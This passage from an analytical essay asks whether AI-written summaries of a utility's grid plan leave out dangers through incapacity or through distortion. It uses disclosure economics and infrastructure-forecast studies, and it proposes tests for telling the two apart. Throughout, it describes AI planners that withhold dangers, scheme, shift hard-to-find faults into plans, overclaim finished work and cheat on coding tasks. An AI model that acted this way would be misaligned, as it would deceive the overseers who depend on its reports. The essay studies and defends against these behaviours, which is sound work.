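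For this plan, absolute incapacity is a narrower problem than it first appears. A list of consequences and a decent simulator are enough to protect the hospital. The problem remains for harms that nobody thought to list, risks that no trustworthy simulation covers, and estimates that the summarizer can't give the board good reason to accept. A plan to reorganise a city's economy would involve far more of these than a plan to maintain its power lines.

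### Lessons from chess and algebra

There is some direct evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its internal activity for concepts that affected its choice of moves. They kept those that another AI could learn from examples and that were unusual in human play. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, together with AlphaZero's moves. Afterward, all four found AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kinds more often than before.

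So a concept can be foreign to human experts and still be teachable. But the researchers had filtered out concepts they couldn't teach to another AI, so we can't tell from the result how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The pupils were also among the best players in the world, and they were studying a game where anyone can replay a position and try a different move. The review board has less expertise, and the city can't replay March to try a different plan.

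A more recent case is the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. Such a map can be undone near any given point if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is never zero. The conjecture is that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes the original everywhere. On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, crediting the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it.

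The counterexample was quick to check but has taken longer to understand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map by computer in an entry dated the same day. The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao published an explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), which notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, point out that the AI offered no explanation, and show that some simple properties account for which combinations of variables appear in the map. Why those terms have their particular coefficients is still an open problem.

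This is encouraging for a summary that names a danger, since an engineer can confirm the danger in minutes without knowing how anyone found it, but it doesn't help with a claim that the plan is safe. Mathematicians could also settle the matter completely by calculating, because they had the whole map. Calculation can settle what a grid plan does in a simulator, but the board only finds out afterwards whether the simulator matches the city.

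### How often neutral summarizers go wrong

Summarizers with nothing to gain make mistakes even on stories. Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, trained a small language model to summarize short stories and television scripts of about 7,600 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Its summary of one science fiction story contained errors that made no one look better. It merged two characters, invented a scene in which the heroes sound a siren again, and placed a gift-giving at the wrong point in the plot.

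Grenander and colleagues had the model write an outline first to reduce such errors, but this didn't help. The summaries mostly followed their outlines, and the outlines contained inventions about as often as the summaries did. When the researchers instead used outlines written by a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, coverage of the main events rose by 10% and faithfulness to the story by 6%, which suggests relative incapacity. The evidence is limited, since people evaluated summaries of only five stories and the smaller model had 3.8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems.

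Stronger models still miss things. The agents tested by Smyth and colleagues missed defects even when they had all the evidence in front of them. Those agents may have had other reasons to cut corners, so some of their misses may not have been honest errors, but the documents they reviewed resembled a plan much more than a story does.

The stories are probably an easier test than the grid plan in one important respect, because the events the summarizer has to report are on the page. The switching plan never states that the hospital loses its backup, so a summarizer could reproduce every action correctly and still not tell the board about the loss.

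### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are closer to the grid plan, because a reader has to judge what will happen if somebody carries them out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

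Guessing would score 50%. The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Nearly all the other models were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, which makes it hard to rank the models. Still, being good at other tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at this one.

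None of these models stood to gain from either proposal, so their poor scores look like incapacity. The test conditions may be partly responsible. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. A utility could give its summarizer days. The models also did better when the two proposals addressed different questions, with Fable 5 scoring 69% on those pairs. When both proposals addressed the same question, the models seemed to focus too much on how well each one answered it.

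The human figure also needs care, because the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion and without the filter for strong confidence. The benchmark therefore covers only the minority of cases in which experts have a firm shared view, and it measures agreement with those experts, not whether the research would have succeeded. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, but its labels also come from reviewers' scores. Neither benchmark would register a flaw that experts and models both overlooked.

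Models do better when they can try things. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, and its best model exceeded the expert baseline once it had feedback from experiments. For the utility, this supports running simulations before writing the summary, and approving the plan a month at a time so that the summarizer can compare its forecasts with what happened. But if January goes well, that is little evidence about what will happen when two outages first overlap in March.

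## How each failure can pass for the other

A writer that never found the danger to the hospital and a writer that found it and kept quiet can produce the same summary. Honest writers miss things, so a dishonest one can leave out the danger and expect the board to blame the difficulty of the plan. The board may also suspect an honest writer that did its best.

### Why a little real ignorance makes silence pay

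Economists encountered this problem in company accounts. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the earnings. Investors should be able to infer bad news from a manager's silence. Kevin Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains why with students whose grades are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing theirs. The silent average then drops to 2.45, more students reveal their grades, and this continues until no one can hide a low grade by staying silent.

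When silence is taken as a bad sign, people disclose one after another to avoid suspicion. This unraveling stops early if some people have nothing to reveal and nobody can tell who they are. Dye built a model on this idea, and Jung and Kwon (1988) developed it further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

Let x be a plan's true worth to the board, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let p be the chance that the planner knows x. A planner that knows x can only report it truthfully or stay silent, and one that doesn't know x has to stay silent. The board rates the plan at its expected worth given the planner's report or silence, and the planner tries to get the highest rating it can.

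Let t be the rating the board gives when it hears nothing. A planner that knows x reports it if x is above t and otherwise keeps quiet. The board therefore hears nothing in two situations. With probability 1 − p the planner doesn't know x, and these plans are worth 1/2 on average. With probability p × t the planner is hiding a value below t, and these plans are worth t/2 on average. A board that reasons correctly sets t to the average over both:

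t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

Multiplying out gives p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance the planner knows (p) | It hides values below (t) | Planner silent | Silent because it didn't know | Silent because it hid the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% of plans | 1% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 10% | 22% |
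| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 50% | 21% |

When the planner is ignorant about one plan in a hundred, it can hide the truth about nine others. As plans get harder, the probability p that the planner knows the truth falls, and planners that do know it hide it more often. The share of all plans whose value is hidden peaks at 25%, when p is 0.75, and then declines because fewer planners have anything to hide.

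The board's ratings are right on average but wrong for both kinds of silent planner. At p = 0.9, the board rates every silent planner's plan at 0.24. These plans are worth an average of 0.5 when the planner didn't know the value and 0.12 when the planner hid it. The board therefore rates the first group at less than half its average value and the second at twice its average value.

Kevin Smith notes that the "uninformed" manager could also have the information but no credible way to convey it. The model then also covers a planner that recognises a dangerous pattern in 300 switching actions but can't explain it to accountants. Each honest reason for being unable to explain lowers p and makes it easier for planners that could have explained to stay silent without being detected.

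### Which assumptions fail for AI summaries

The rule against lying fails most clearly, since the agents in OverclaimBench often claimed to have read every file when they hadn't. Staying silent is the planner's best way to mislead the board only when the board can check the facts, such as whether a line is live on a given date.

The model also assumes that the board notices when the planner stays silent. It is easy to see that a company has skipped its usual forecast, but harder to see that a fluent two-page summary of the grid plan has left out the hospital. If the board treats a summary without bad news as average, it rates silence at 0.5, and the planner can hide everything below 0.5 however large p is, which is a worse result than any row of the table. The board could make omissions visible by requiring an entry for each hospital, but it can only require entries for dangers it has thought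 of.

The probability p doesn't have to stay fixed either. In *Value creation with Dye's disclosure option* (Ostaszewski and Gietzmann, 2008), the manager chooses how likely it is to be informed, and it never chooses certainty. A planner under similar incentives might learn to run fewer safety checks, and could then truthfully say that it knew of no danger.

Other failures make the model too pessimistic about disclosure. It assumes a sender that cares only about today's rating, yet managers often announce bad news. Kevin Smith cites research by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that found voluntary disclosure models unable to explain how often managers do this, and suggests reputation and the fear of lawsuits as possible reasons. An AI planner may have nothing like a fear of lawsuits, but its developer can train it to report dangers, and that training may hold even when silence would earn a better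 rating. The model describes what a planner gains from silence, but other evidence is needed to show that a particular planner has learned to pursue that gain.

### When the fault moves into the plan

An honest summarizer would stop this, since it reports whatever it finds. But if the planner's utility still rewards approval, the planner can get the same benefit from plans whose faults the summarizer can't find or explain.

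Suppose planners produce 1,000 plans. Of these, 100 have a fault that fits in one sentence, and the summarizer reports 95 of them. Another 100 have a fault that is hard to find or state, and the summarizer reports 20 of those. The board rejects every plan with a reported fault and approves the other 885. The two kinds of fault were equally common before the review, but among the approved plans the hard ones outnumber the easy ones by 80 to 5.

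The review still cut the share of flawed plans from 20% to under 10%. Even hard-to-state faults became slightly rarer, at 9% of approved plans instead of 10%. Selection would make these faults more common only if they came with something the board likes, which they might on the grid. Cutting safety margins saves money, the savings are easy to report, and the utility will want to run the cheapest approved plan or train the next planner on it. This can happen even if no planner intends it or knows that its plan has a fault.

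This is an argument, and economic theory gives it only qualified support. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018), in *Disclosure and Choice*, extend Dye's model to an agent that first chooses a project and may later get evidence of how it turned out, which it can show or hide. Suppose a steady plan is always worth 4, while a risky one is worth 6 or 0 with equal chance, so 3 on average. The board can't see which kind the planner chose. If it expects the steady plan, it rates silence at 4. A planner that secretly switches to the risky plan can then show the evidence when the plan is worth 6 and say nothing when it is worth 0. If the chance of getting evidence is q, its average rating is

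(1 − q) × 4 + q × (½ × 4 + ½ × 6) = 4 + q

This is more than 4, so the planner won't stick to the steady plan. When q is at most one half, the planner chooses the risky plan in the only equilibrium. The board expects this, and the average rating falls to 3. Controlling the evidence therefore leads the planner to choose a worse plan and leaves it worse off than if it had never had that control.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that, in their model, an agent with no control over disclosure chooses the best project, even if some projects are less likely than others to produce evidence. This supports using a separate summarizer only if the chance of disclosure does not depend on whether the news is good or bad. An honest summarizer that nearly always reports the savings but seldom manages to report the fault breaks that condition, and for the planner it works much like a writer that hides bad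 news.

Another of their results counts against the argument. When the agent controls disclosure and two projects differ only in how likely they are to yield evidence, it picks the more transparent one, because that gives it more chances to show a success. A planner that writes its own summaries may therefore prefer plans whose successes are easy to show. The incentive to choose plans with obscure faults should be strongest when someone else reports the bad news.

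Complexity is a poor sign of such a fault. Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, model a designer who chooses both a product's quality and how hard it is to evaluate, and a buyer who can learn about quality only imperfectly. If the buyer is inclined to accept, the designer may complicate even a good product so that the buyer doesn't misread it and reject it. The designer of a bad product may simplify it if the buyer is inclined to refuse, hoping the buyer will mistake it for a good one. Designers whose interests are closer to the buyer's make products that are both better and more complex. But complexity rises while quality falls when buyers are keen or competition is weak, so a board that badly needs the savings and has only one planner has the most reason to worry.

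The closest evidence from AI is the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human approval made wrong programs harder to read and harder to catch with tests. Before the training, wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. But people judged those programs directly, without a summarizer. Work can also become hard to read even when approval isn't rewarded. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, and its solutions became almost unreadable too. To test the argument, a developer could train two planners from the same starting point, one on simulated results and one on approval by a board that reads honest summaries. If the argument is right, more of the second planner's faults should get past the summarizer.

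Until someone runs that experiment, a utility could easily misread its own failures. The summarizer would pass every honesty test and still miss the hospital. The utility would then conclude that grid plans are hard to explain, without realizing that the planner's stake in approval had helped make them so.

### Honest difficulty that looks like evasion

The opposite mistake is to assume a writer is being dishonest when the subject is just hard to explain. On earnings calls, managers present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. Researchers had often read long sentences and long words on these calls as attempts to hide something. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, separated complex language that hides information from complex language that informs.

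They took the analysts as their yardstick. Analysts discuss the same company on the same call and have little reason to obscure anything, so the complexity of their language indicates how much the subject needs. The measure is the Fog index, which equals 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with more than two syllables). Bushee and Huang (2024), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, set out the regression:

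Fog(manager) = β₀ + β₁ × Fog(analysts) + business complexity variables + e

The business variables include the company's size, debt, acquisitions, research spending and restructuring costs. The value the equation predicts for a manager is the information component. The remainder, e, is the obfuscation component, the complexity that neither the analysts' language nor the business variables explain.

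Bushee, Gow and Taylor checked the split against information asymmetry, the gap between what better- and worse-informed investors know. According to Arnold's (2018) summary of the study, they used 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011 and measured the gap by how illiquid the company's shares were. The gap tended to be wider when calls contained more obfuscation and narrower when they contained more information. At median values, obfuscation accounted for as much as a 12% loss of liquidity. Complex language from poorly performing companies was generally a mixture of the two, so a reader who took all of it for evasion would have been partly wrong.

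In a later sample of almost 30,000 calls, Bushee and Huang found that the obfuscation component predicted lower earnings growth the following year, and the information component predicted higher growth. Analysts revised their forecasts in the right direction for both. Investors marked shares down at once for obfuscation, but responded to the information component only after the call, once analysts' reports came out. Bushee and Huang suggest that analysts did better because they could ask questions. A review board that reads accounts but asks no questions is in the investors' position, and may not recognise that a technical account is honest.

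However, the remainder in a regression can reflect clumsy speaking, or difficulty in the business that the variables miss, as well as intent. Siano and Wysocki found that readability scores largely follow how many numbers a text contains, and that this accounts for much of what earlier studies had credited to readability. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, looked at company announcements from 1994 to 2019 and found that language was most complex around very good news as well as very bad news, and simpler in between.

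The utility could use the same measure by having an engineer question the planner about the grid plan and comparing the complexity of the answers with that of the questions. This would be a weak test here, because a language model can leave out the hospital and describe the savings in short, clear sentences that would get an excellent score on the Fog index.

### Tests on the writer

Human judgement alone sorts these cases imperfectly. When Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected reports of AI scheming, they had two experts score 52 posts. The experts' agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For the full collection, they used an AI classifier and told it to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors. That rule is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it also gives a silent planner the benefit of the doubt it relies on. The utility can learn more by changing the conditions and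 seeing what happens to the summaries.

The most direct test is to vary the writer's stake. The utility could ask the planner to summarize the same plans twice, once for the board's decision and once for an archive, after telling it that the decision is final. If the archive summaries report more dangers, their omission from the board's summaries was distortion. If nothing changes, the utility has learned little, because a trained habit of overselling would persist under the new instructions and a scheming planner might not believe them. Retraining a copy without the reward for approval is a stronger test, though it may also change the copy's skills. To reliably tell a reporting rate of 40% from one of 50% in either test, the utility would need nearly 400 separate plans in each condition, or fewer if the same plans appear in both.

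It could also check whether errors lean towards approval. If 31 of a planner's 40 errors make the plan look better, chance is an unlikely explanation, since fair coin flips would give a split that lopsided in the planner's favour about once in 3,000 tries. But an honest writer can produce the same lean. Leaving out a danger always makes a plan look better, so a summarizer that can't find overlapping outages will favour the plan every time it misses one. The comparison therefore has to include good news that is equally hard to find, such as two jobs that could share one outage and save a day's work. A writer that misses 60% of both is probably having trouble understanding the plan. If it misses 60% of the dangers but only 20% of the hidden savings, its account is biased, though the cause might be a habit picked up from promotional text rather than a reward for approval.

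Asking the planner afterwards, as Greenblatt did, can show whether it had the knowledge, but the question also hints at the danger. To check how much the hint matters, the utility should ask the same question of a fresh copy that has seen only the finished plan, and also ask that copy about safe plans. If the fresh copy finds the danger just as often, the planner's answer doesn't prove that it knew while it was writing. A denial proves even less, since a planner that hid the danger would also deny it.

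Jung and Kwon's article contains a neater test for withheld information. If investors learn some bad news for themselves and the manager then reveals that things aren't as bad as they feared, the manager must have known all along. In the same way, an engineer could tell the planner that the hospital loses its backup on 14 March. If the planner replies with a restoration estimate that it saved before writing the summary, it had considered the hospital and left it out. A new calculation made in reply wouldn't show whether it had considered the hospital earlier.

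Questions like these may also deter concealment. Dye showed in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms hide less when investors are more likely to find out whether the firm had information. In the example with p = 0.9, if the board has an even chance of learning, before it rates the plan, whether the planner knew the plan's worth, the planner hides that worth only when it is below 0.17, rather than below 0.24. The gain is modest partly because the only penalty for getting caught is a lower rating for that plan. However, a planner that never looked for the danger would pass all these questions.

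If a different model with the same access reports the hospital, then reporting it was possible. The planner may still have missed it through either bias or lack of skill, since the new model may be less biased or better at reading switching plans. The result is stronger evidence of bias when the new writer is weaker than the planner at grid tasks, because greater skill is then an unlikely explanation. If the new writer also fails, it may share the planner's blind spots, or the plan may have been chosen over others because its fault is hard to report.

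### Tests on the plan and its readers

All these comparisons are easier when the utility knows what the summary should have contained. It can plant faults, as OverclaimBench did, by editing old plans so that a hospital loses its backup. A summarizer that catches all 60 of 60 planted faults probably misses fewer than 5% of faults like them. That estimate applies only to the kinds of faults that engineers thought of and could describe, so the test tends to overstate how well a summarizer would do on faults that nobody has a name for. The test is also weak evidence about the planner's honesty unless the utility first confirms that the planner noticed the fault. And a planner may treat an odd edit as a sign that someone is testing it.

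A summary can mention the hospital and still fail, so the utility should also test whether people who read it can predict what the plan will do. It might ask them which of the city's 20 hospitals will lack a backup at some point, and when, then compare their answers with a simulation. It shouldn't score overall accuracy, because a reader who answers "none" is right about 19 of the 20 hospitals. The question also reveals that hospitals matter, so some readers should describe the plan's main dangers in their own words before they see it. Others should answer without a summary, to show how much people can guess.

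Readers should also state how confident they are. In an experiment with 203 people by Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp, investors given hard-to-read company reports turned more to outside information (American Accounting Association, 2017). Readable reports may lead investors to rely on them too much. A polished summary could likewise make the board more confident without making it any better at predicting a blackout. Poor predictions would show that the summary failed, but not whether the writer was dishonest, ignorant or unclear.

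Comparing several independent summaries takes little work, and a disagreement gives an engineer something to check. Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose each of five summarizers misses 40% of dangers. If the misses are independent, all five miss the same danger only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But if 30% of dangers are undetectable to all five, and each misses a seventh of the rest, each still misses 40% overall, and all five miss about 30% of dangers together. The utility can tell these situations apart by planting faults and counting how often all five summarizers miss the same one. Five summaries would also agree if they repeated the same false note from the planner.

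### A trial on the grid planner

Suppose the utility edits 100 old plans so that each leaves a hospital without backup, then has the planner rework the crew schedules to make sure it has worked through the faulty versions. The planner, which is rewarded for summaries the board approves, reports the danger in 35 plans. A copy retrained without that reward reports it in the same 35 and 25 more. A separate summarizer reports it in 20 plans where neither version of the planner did, and none of the three reports it in the remaining 20.

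If the retraining changed only the incentive, the 25 extra reports measure distortion. The next 20 cases are relative incapacity, since another writer succeeded. The last 20 may be absolute incapacity, though a better summarizer could show otherwise. Suppose also that the separate summarizer reports dangers in 70 plans, but accountants who read its summaries reject only 55 of those plans. In the other 15, the summarizer found the danger but failed to convey it to the accountants.

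These figures would describe old plans with planted faults. To find out whether faults are moving into the plans, the utility needs newer ones. It could pay engineers to spend several weeks on a random sample of approved plans and count the serious faults that the summarizer missed. If the summarizer misses a far larger share of the serious faults in this sample than of the planted ones, the approved plans contain faults that are harder to find. Some gap would appear even with a perfectly honest planner, because any review removes the easy faults first. Stronger evidence would be a gap that widens as the planner trains on the board's approvals but doesn't widen for a planner that trains on simulated results.

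## Which failure dominates under which assumptions about alignment

Until the utility has run such a trial, it has to guess which failure to guard against, based on what it assumes the planner is trying to do. Governments face a similar question about the promoters of railways, tunnels and opera houses, who also give misleading accounts of their plans, sometimes dishonestly and sometimes in good faith.

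### Railways, roads and concert halls

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) sets bad luck aside and gives two reasons why big projects so often cost more and deliver less than their planners forecast. Delusion is honest optimism, which arises when planners focus on their own project's details and forget how similar projects turned out. Deception is deliberate misstatement to win approval or funding.

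The likely cause depends on whether the planners' incentives match those of the people who approve the project, and whether the planners can learn from frequent, similar decisions with quick, clear results.

| | Good chance to learn | Poor chance to learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Incentives aligned** | Few errors (weather forecasts) | Delusion (start-ups run by their owners) |
| **Incentives misaligned** | Deception (release dates for computer games) | Both (one-off concert halls and stadiums) |

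Entrepreneurs who own most of their company gain nothing by fooling themselves, yet a third of them think success is certain, and over 80% of such ventures fail. Games companies release many titles and know how long the work takes, but they keep announcing release dates they will miss, to stop customers from buying a rival's game. The largest errors occur when people deceive both themselves and others.

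Rail costs overrun by about twice as much as road costs on average. Rail planners also forecast about twice as many passengers as actually travel, while road forecasts show no such bias. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" was a stated main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Rail promoters typically compete for grants from a limited national budget, so a city with a modest forecast can lose the money to another city. Road agencies usually receive a block of money that their projects don't compete for in the same way.

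Road agencies also get more practice, because they build roads more often than rail agencies build railways. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from incentives. The stated causes are more direct evidence, but people have good reasons not to admit to slanting a forecast, so 25% may be too low. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also caution that the zero for roads doesn't mean road forecasts are never deceptive.

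Chemical plants make a cleaner comparison, because the same companies build both familiar plants and plants that use new technology, with similar incentives. Their forecasts are more accurate for the familiar plants. A study of 44 pioneering plants found that they cost more than twice the initial estimate. Inexperience evidently matters even when incentives are similar, although new technology also gives a manager who wants a project approved more room to hide bad news.

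### Why the two failures need different remedies

Deception and delusion need different remedies, because a course in statistics won't reform a planner who knowingly conceals the true cost, and a fine won't correct one who sincerely believes a misleading forecast. Against deception, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend making promoters pay part of any overrun, having independent auditors examine forecasts, and requiring private lenders to risk at least a third of the capital. Against delusion, they recommend the "outside view", which starts from how similar projects turned out.

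Suppose a planner expects a railway to cost $4 billion, similar railways cost $7 billion on average, and the correlation between such forecasts and the final costs is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = $5.2 billion.

The outside view also gives some protection against deception, because it relies on what other projects cost rather than on the promoter's claims. In 2004 the promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh estimated its cost at £255 million and added 25% for contingencies, for a total of about £319 million. Reviewers compared it with 46 other rail projects and concluded that even a budget of £357 million would carry a 50% risk of an overrun.

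The utility could use the same method. If 3 of the last 60 plans with favourable summaries led to a blackout that the summary hadn't mentioned, the board should start by assuming a risk of about 5% for the next one, however reassuring its summary. This works even if the planner is dishonest and the board doesn't understand the plan. But the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge, and a new planner may produce plans unlike any in the utility's records.

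Infrastructure forecasts also differ from summaries of AI plans because a promoter who knows the real cost of a tunnel can state it in one sentence. Delusion therefore corresponds only to a writer that doesn't know the danger, and the forecasts offer no evidence about how often a writer knows a danger but can't make the board understand it.

Human promoters also respond to their present circumstances, so a treasury can change their behaviour by changing who pays for overruns. An AI may oversell out of a habit it learned in training, even in a job where it gains nothing by it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues would probably classify such a habit, if unwitting, as delusion. It counts as distortion here because different rewards in training would have prevented it.

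An AI planner can practise on millions of simulated plans, while a city may build one concert hall in a generation. If the simulator is accurate, the planner may have a better chance to learn than any human promoter.

### Four assumptions about the planner

Suppose each of 100 plans contains one danger. Let q be the share of these dangers that the writer could make the board understand if it tried, and let h be the share of those explainable dangers that it holds back or plays down. The board then misses 1 − q of the dangers through incapacity and q × h through distortion, and learns about the remaining q × (1 − h).

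Distortion can never exceed q, because a writer can only withhold what it could have conveyed.

Every figure in the table below is calculated from invented values. The planner could convey 95 of the 100 dangers in simple plans and 30 of the 100 in very complex ones. A separate summarizer, which has read the plans but didn't design them, could convey 90 and 20. A writer that aims to appear successful withholds 20% of the dangers it could convey in simple plans and 60% in very complex ones.

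| Assumption | Simple plans: distortion, incapacity | Very complex plans: distortion, incapacity | Board learns from the planner (simple, complex) | Board learns from a separate summarizer (simple, complex) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner wants to inform | 0, 5 | 0, 70 | 95, 30 | 90, 20 |
| The planner seeks the look of success | 19, 5 | 18, 70 | 76, 12 | 90, 20 |
| The planner schemes (only plans it uses to deceive) | 95, 5 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 | 90, under 20 |
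| Planner and summarizer both seek the look of success | 19, 5 | 18, 70 | 76, 12 | 72, 8 |

**If the planner is honest and forthcoming,** every failure comes from incapacity. Using a separate summarizer then makes the summaries slightly worse, because the summarizer has to reconstruct information the planner already had. Asking the planner for several summaries may work better, if its errors vary between attempts.

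Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much errors vary. They gave AI models the same tasks at least 30 times and split the total error into bias, which recurs on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. When they averaged several answers from one model, o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. By analogy, several summaries would recover dangers that the planner misses at random, but not those it always misses.

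Hägele and colleagues also infer that advanced AIs are more likely to fail unpredictably than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that their technical definition of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary meaning and that their argument switches between the two. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that their experiments don't establish the conclusion. The result about averaging doesn't depend on that forecast, but it comes from multiple-choice science questions, and nobody has yet repeated it with summaries of plans.

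**The planner tries to look successful.** Such a planner would probably withhold more about complex plans, because graders are less likely to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that training on human approval concentrates an AI's errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. It cites developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts.

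In the table, the planner withholds a share of the dangers it could explain, and that share is three times as large for complex plans as for simple ones. But the planner can explain far fewer dangers in complex plans, so the number lost to distortion is almost the same, at 18 for complex plans and 19 for simple ones. Distortion causes about four fifths of the failures on simple plans and only a fifth on complex ones. A separate summarizer removes the distortion in both cases, but on complex plans the board still learns of only 20 in every 100 dangers.

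**The planner schemes.** A scheming planner has reason to describe most plans accurately, because accuracy earns trust, and it would seldom risk lying about a plan simple enough for the board to check. The table counts only the plans that the planner uses to deceive. A planner that put a danger in the plan itself doesn't have to search for it, so the table assumes that the planner could have explained 60 of the complex dangers instead of 30. Distortion can then be the larger failure even on very complex plans. A separate summarizer helps most in this case, although the planner can choose dangers that it expects the summarizer to miss.

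In April 2026, in the discussion of his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that current AIs are very unlikely to be scheming. He thought that in 2024 he would have put the chance at about 2% for a system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. He expects the risk to rise as AIs get better at thinking through complex plans without writing their reasoning down. If AIs are scheming by the time they can fully automate AI research, he sees only a 50% chance of "smoking gun" evidence. A board therefore can't take the absence of such evidence as proof that its planner is honest.

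**Planner and summarizer share a fault.** If both tend to oversell plans, using a separate summarizer achieves nothing, and the board loses what only the planner knew. The last row of the table is a bad case, because a summarizer that merely skims won't choose its omissions to hide the dangers, whereas a planner seeking approval might. If the two share a blind spot, the failure is incapacity, and the second reading adds nothing. If both are scheming towards the same goal, the board may not learn about any of the dangers.

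A shared fault also makes evidence look stronger than it is. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each suggest a new AI is safe, but all depend on the same assumption about how AIs behave. The grid plan could have the same problem. Suppose one plan in five is dangerous. Safe plans pass every safety check, and dangerous plans pass each one half the time. If ten checks are independent, a plan that passes them all has about a 1 in 4,100 chance of being dangerous. If all ten rely on the same model of the grid and therefore always give the same result, the chance is 1 in 9.

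Bowkis and colleagues add that AIs may make mistakes no human would make, so human reviewers don't think to look for them. Their example is an AI doing research that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Two AIs with similar training could both overlook such a mistake.

### Is distortion or honest error the more serious problem?

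The second assumption, that the planner tries to make its work look successful, is close to Greenblatt's view of current systems. His Redwood Research essay starts from the premise that graders often can't distinguish good work from work that only looks good. Work that only looks good is usually easier to produce, so training on hard-to-check tasks favours it. He also argues that companies will mainly fix the versions of the problem that affect their products, and that these fixes may not carry over to work that even experts struggle to judge.

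The premise about graders holds best at the moment of grading. A commenter on the essay pointed out that much work becomes easier to check with time, and that anyone can judge a strategic memo better six months later, once its predictions have come true or failed. A developer could train on that delayed evidence. The grid plan would produce plenty of it within a year, but the evidence might not reveal a danger that appears only during a rare fault.

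Users can most easily complain about failures they can identify, though another commenter thought they would still notice that their projects had improved overall and would switch to the better model. The argument about commercial pressure has some early support, since commenters reported that Opus 4.7, released within days of the essay, was less prone to leaving work unfinished. But the newer agents in OverclaimBench still misled users in most of their incomplete reviews, so the problem had not gone away by September, at least on long tasks.

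Greenblatt also assumes that much of what he has seen is misalignment rather than lack of skill, though he writes that the balance between the two is unclear for many of his examples. He expects a future he calls "Slopolis", in which very capable AIs produce poor work that looks good, and allows that this could be mostly a capabilities problem or mostly an alignment problem.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing writer on AI safety, replied to him in the comments on the Redwood Research essay that innocent error may be the more serious danger. Both were writing about AIs that do safety research, but the argument also applies to plans. Misalignment shows up even on fairly easy tasks, so people notice it. If developers fixed it, the AIs would seem well aligned, but on the hardest problems they might still give wrong answers that look right to people and to the AIs themselves.

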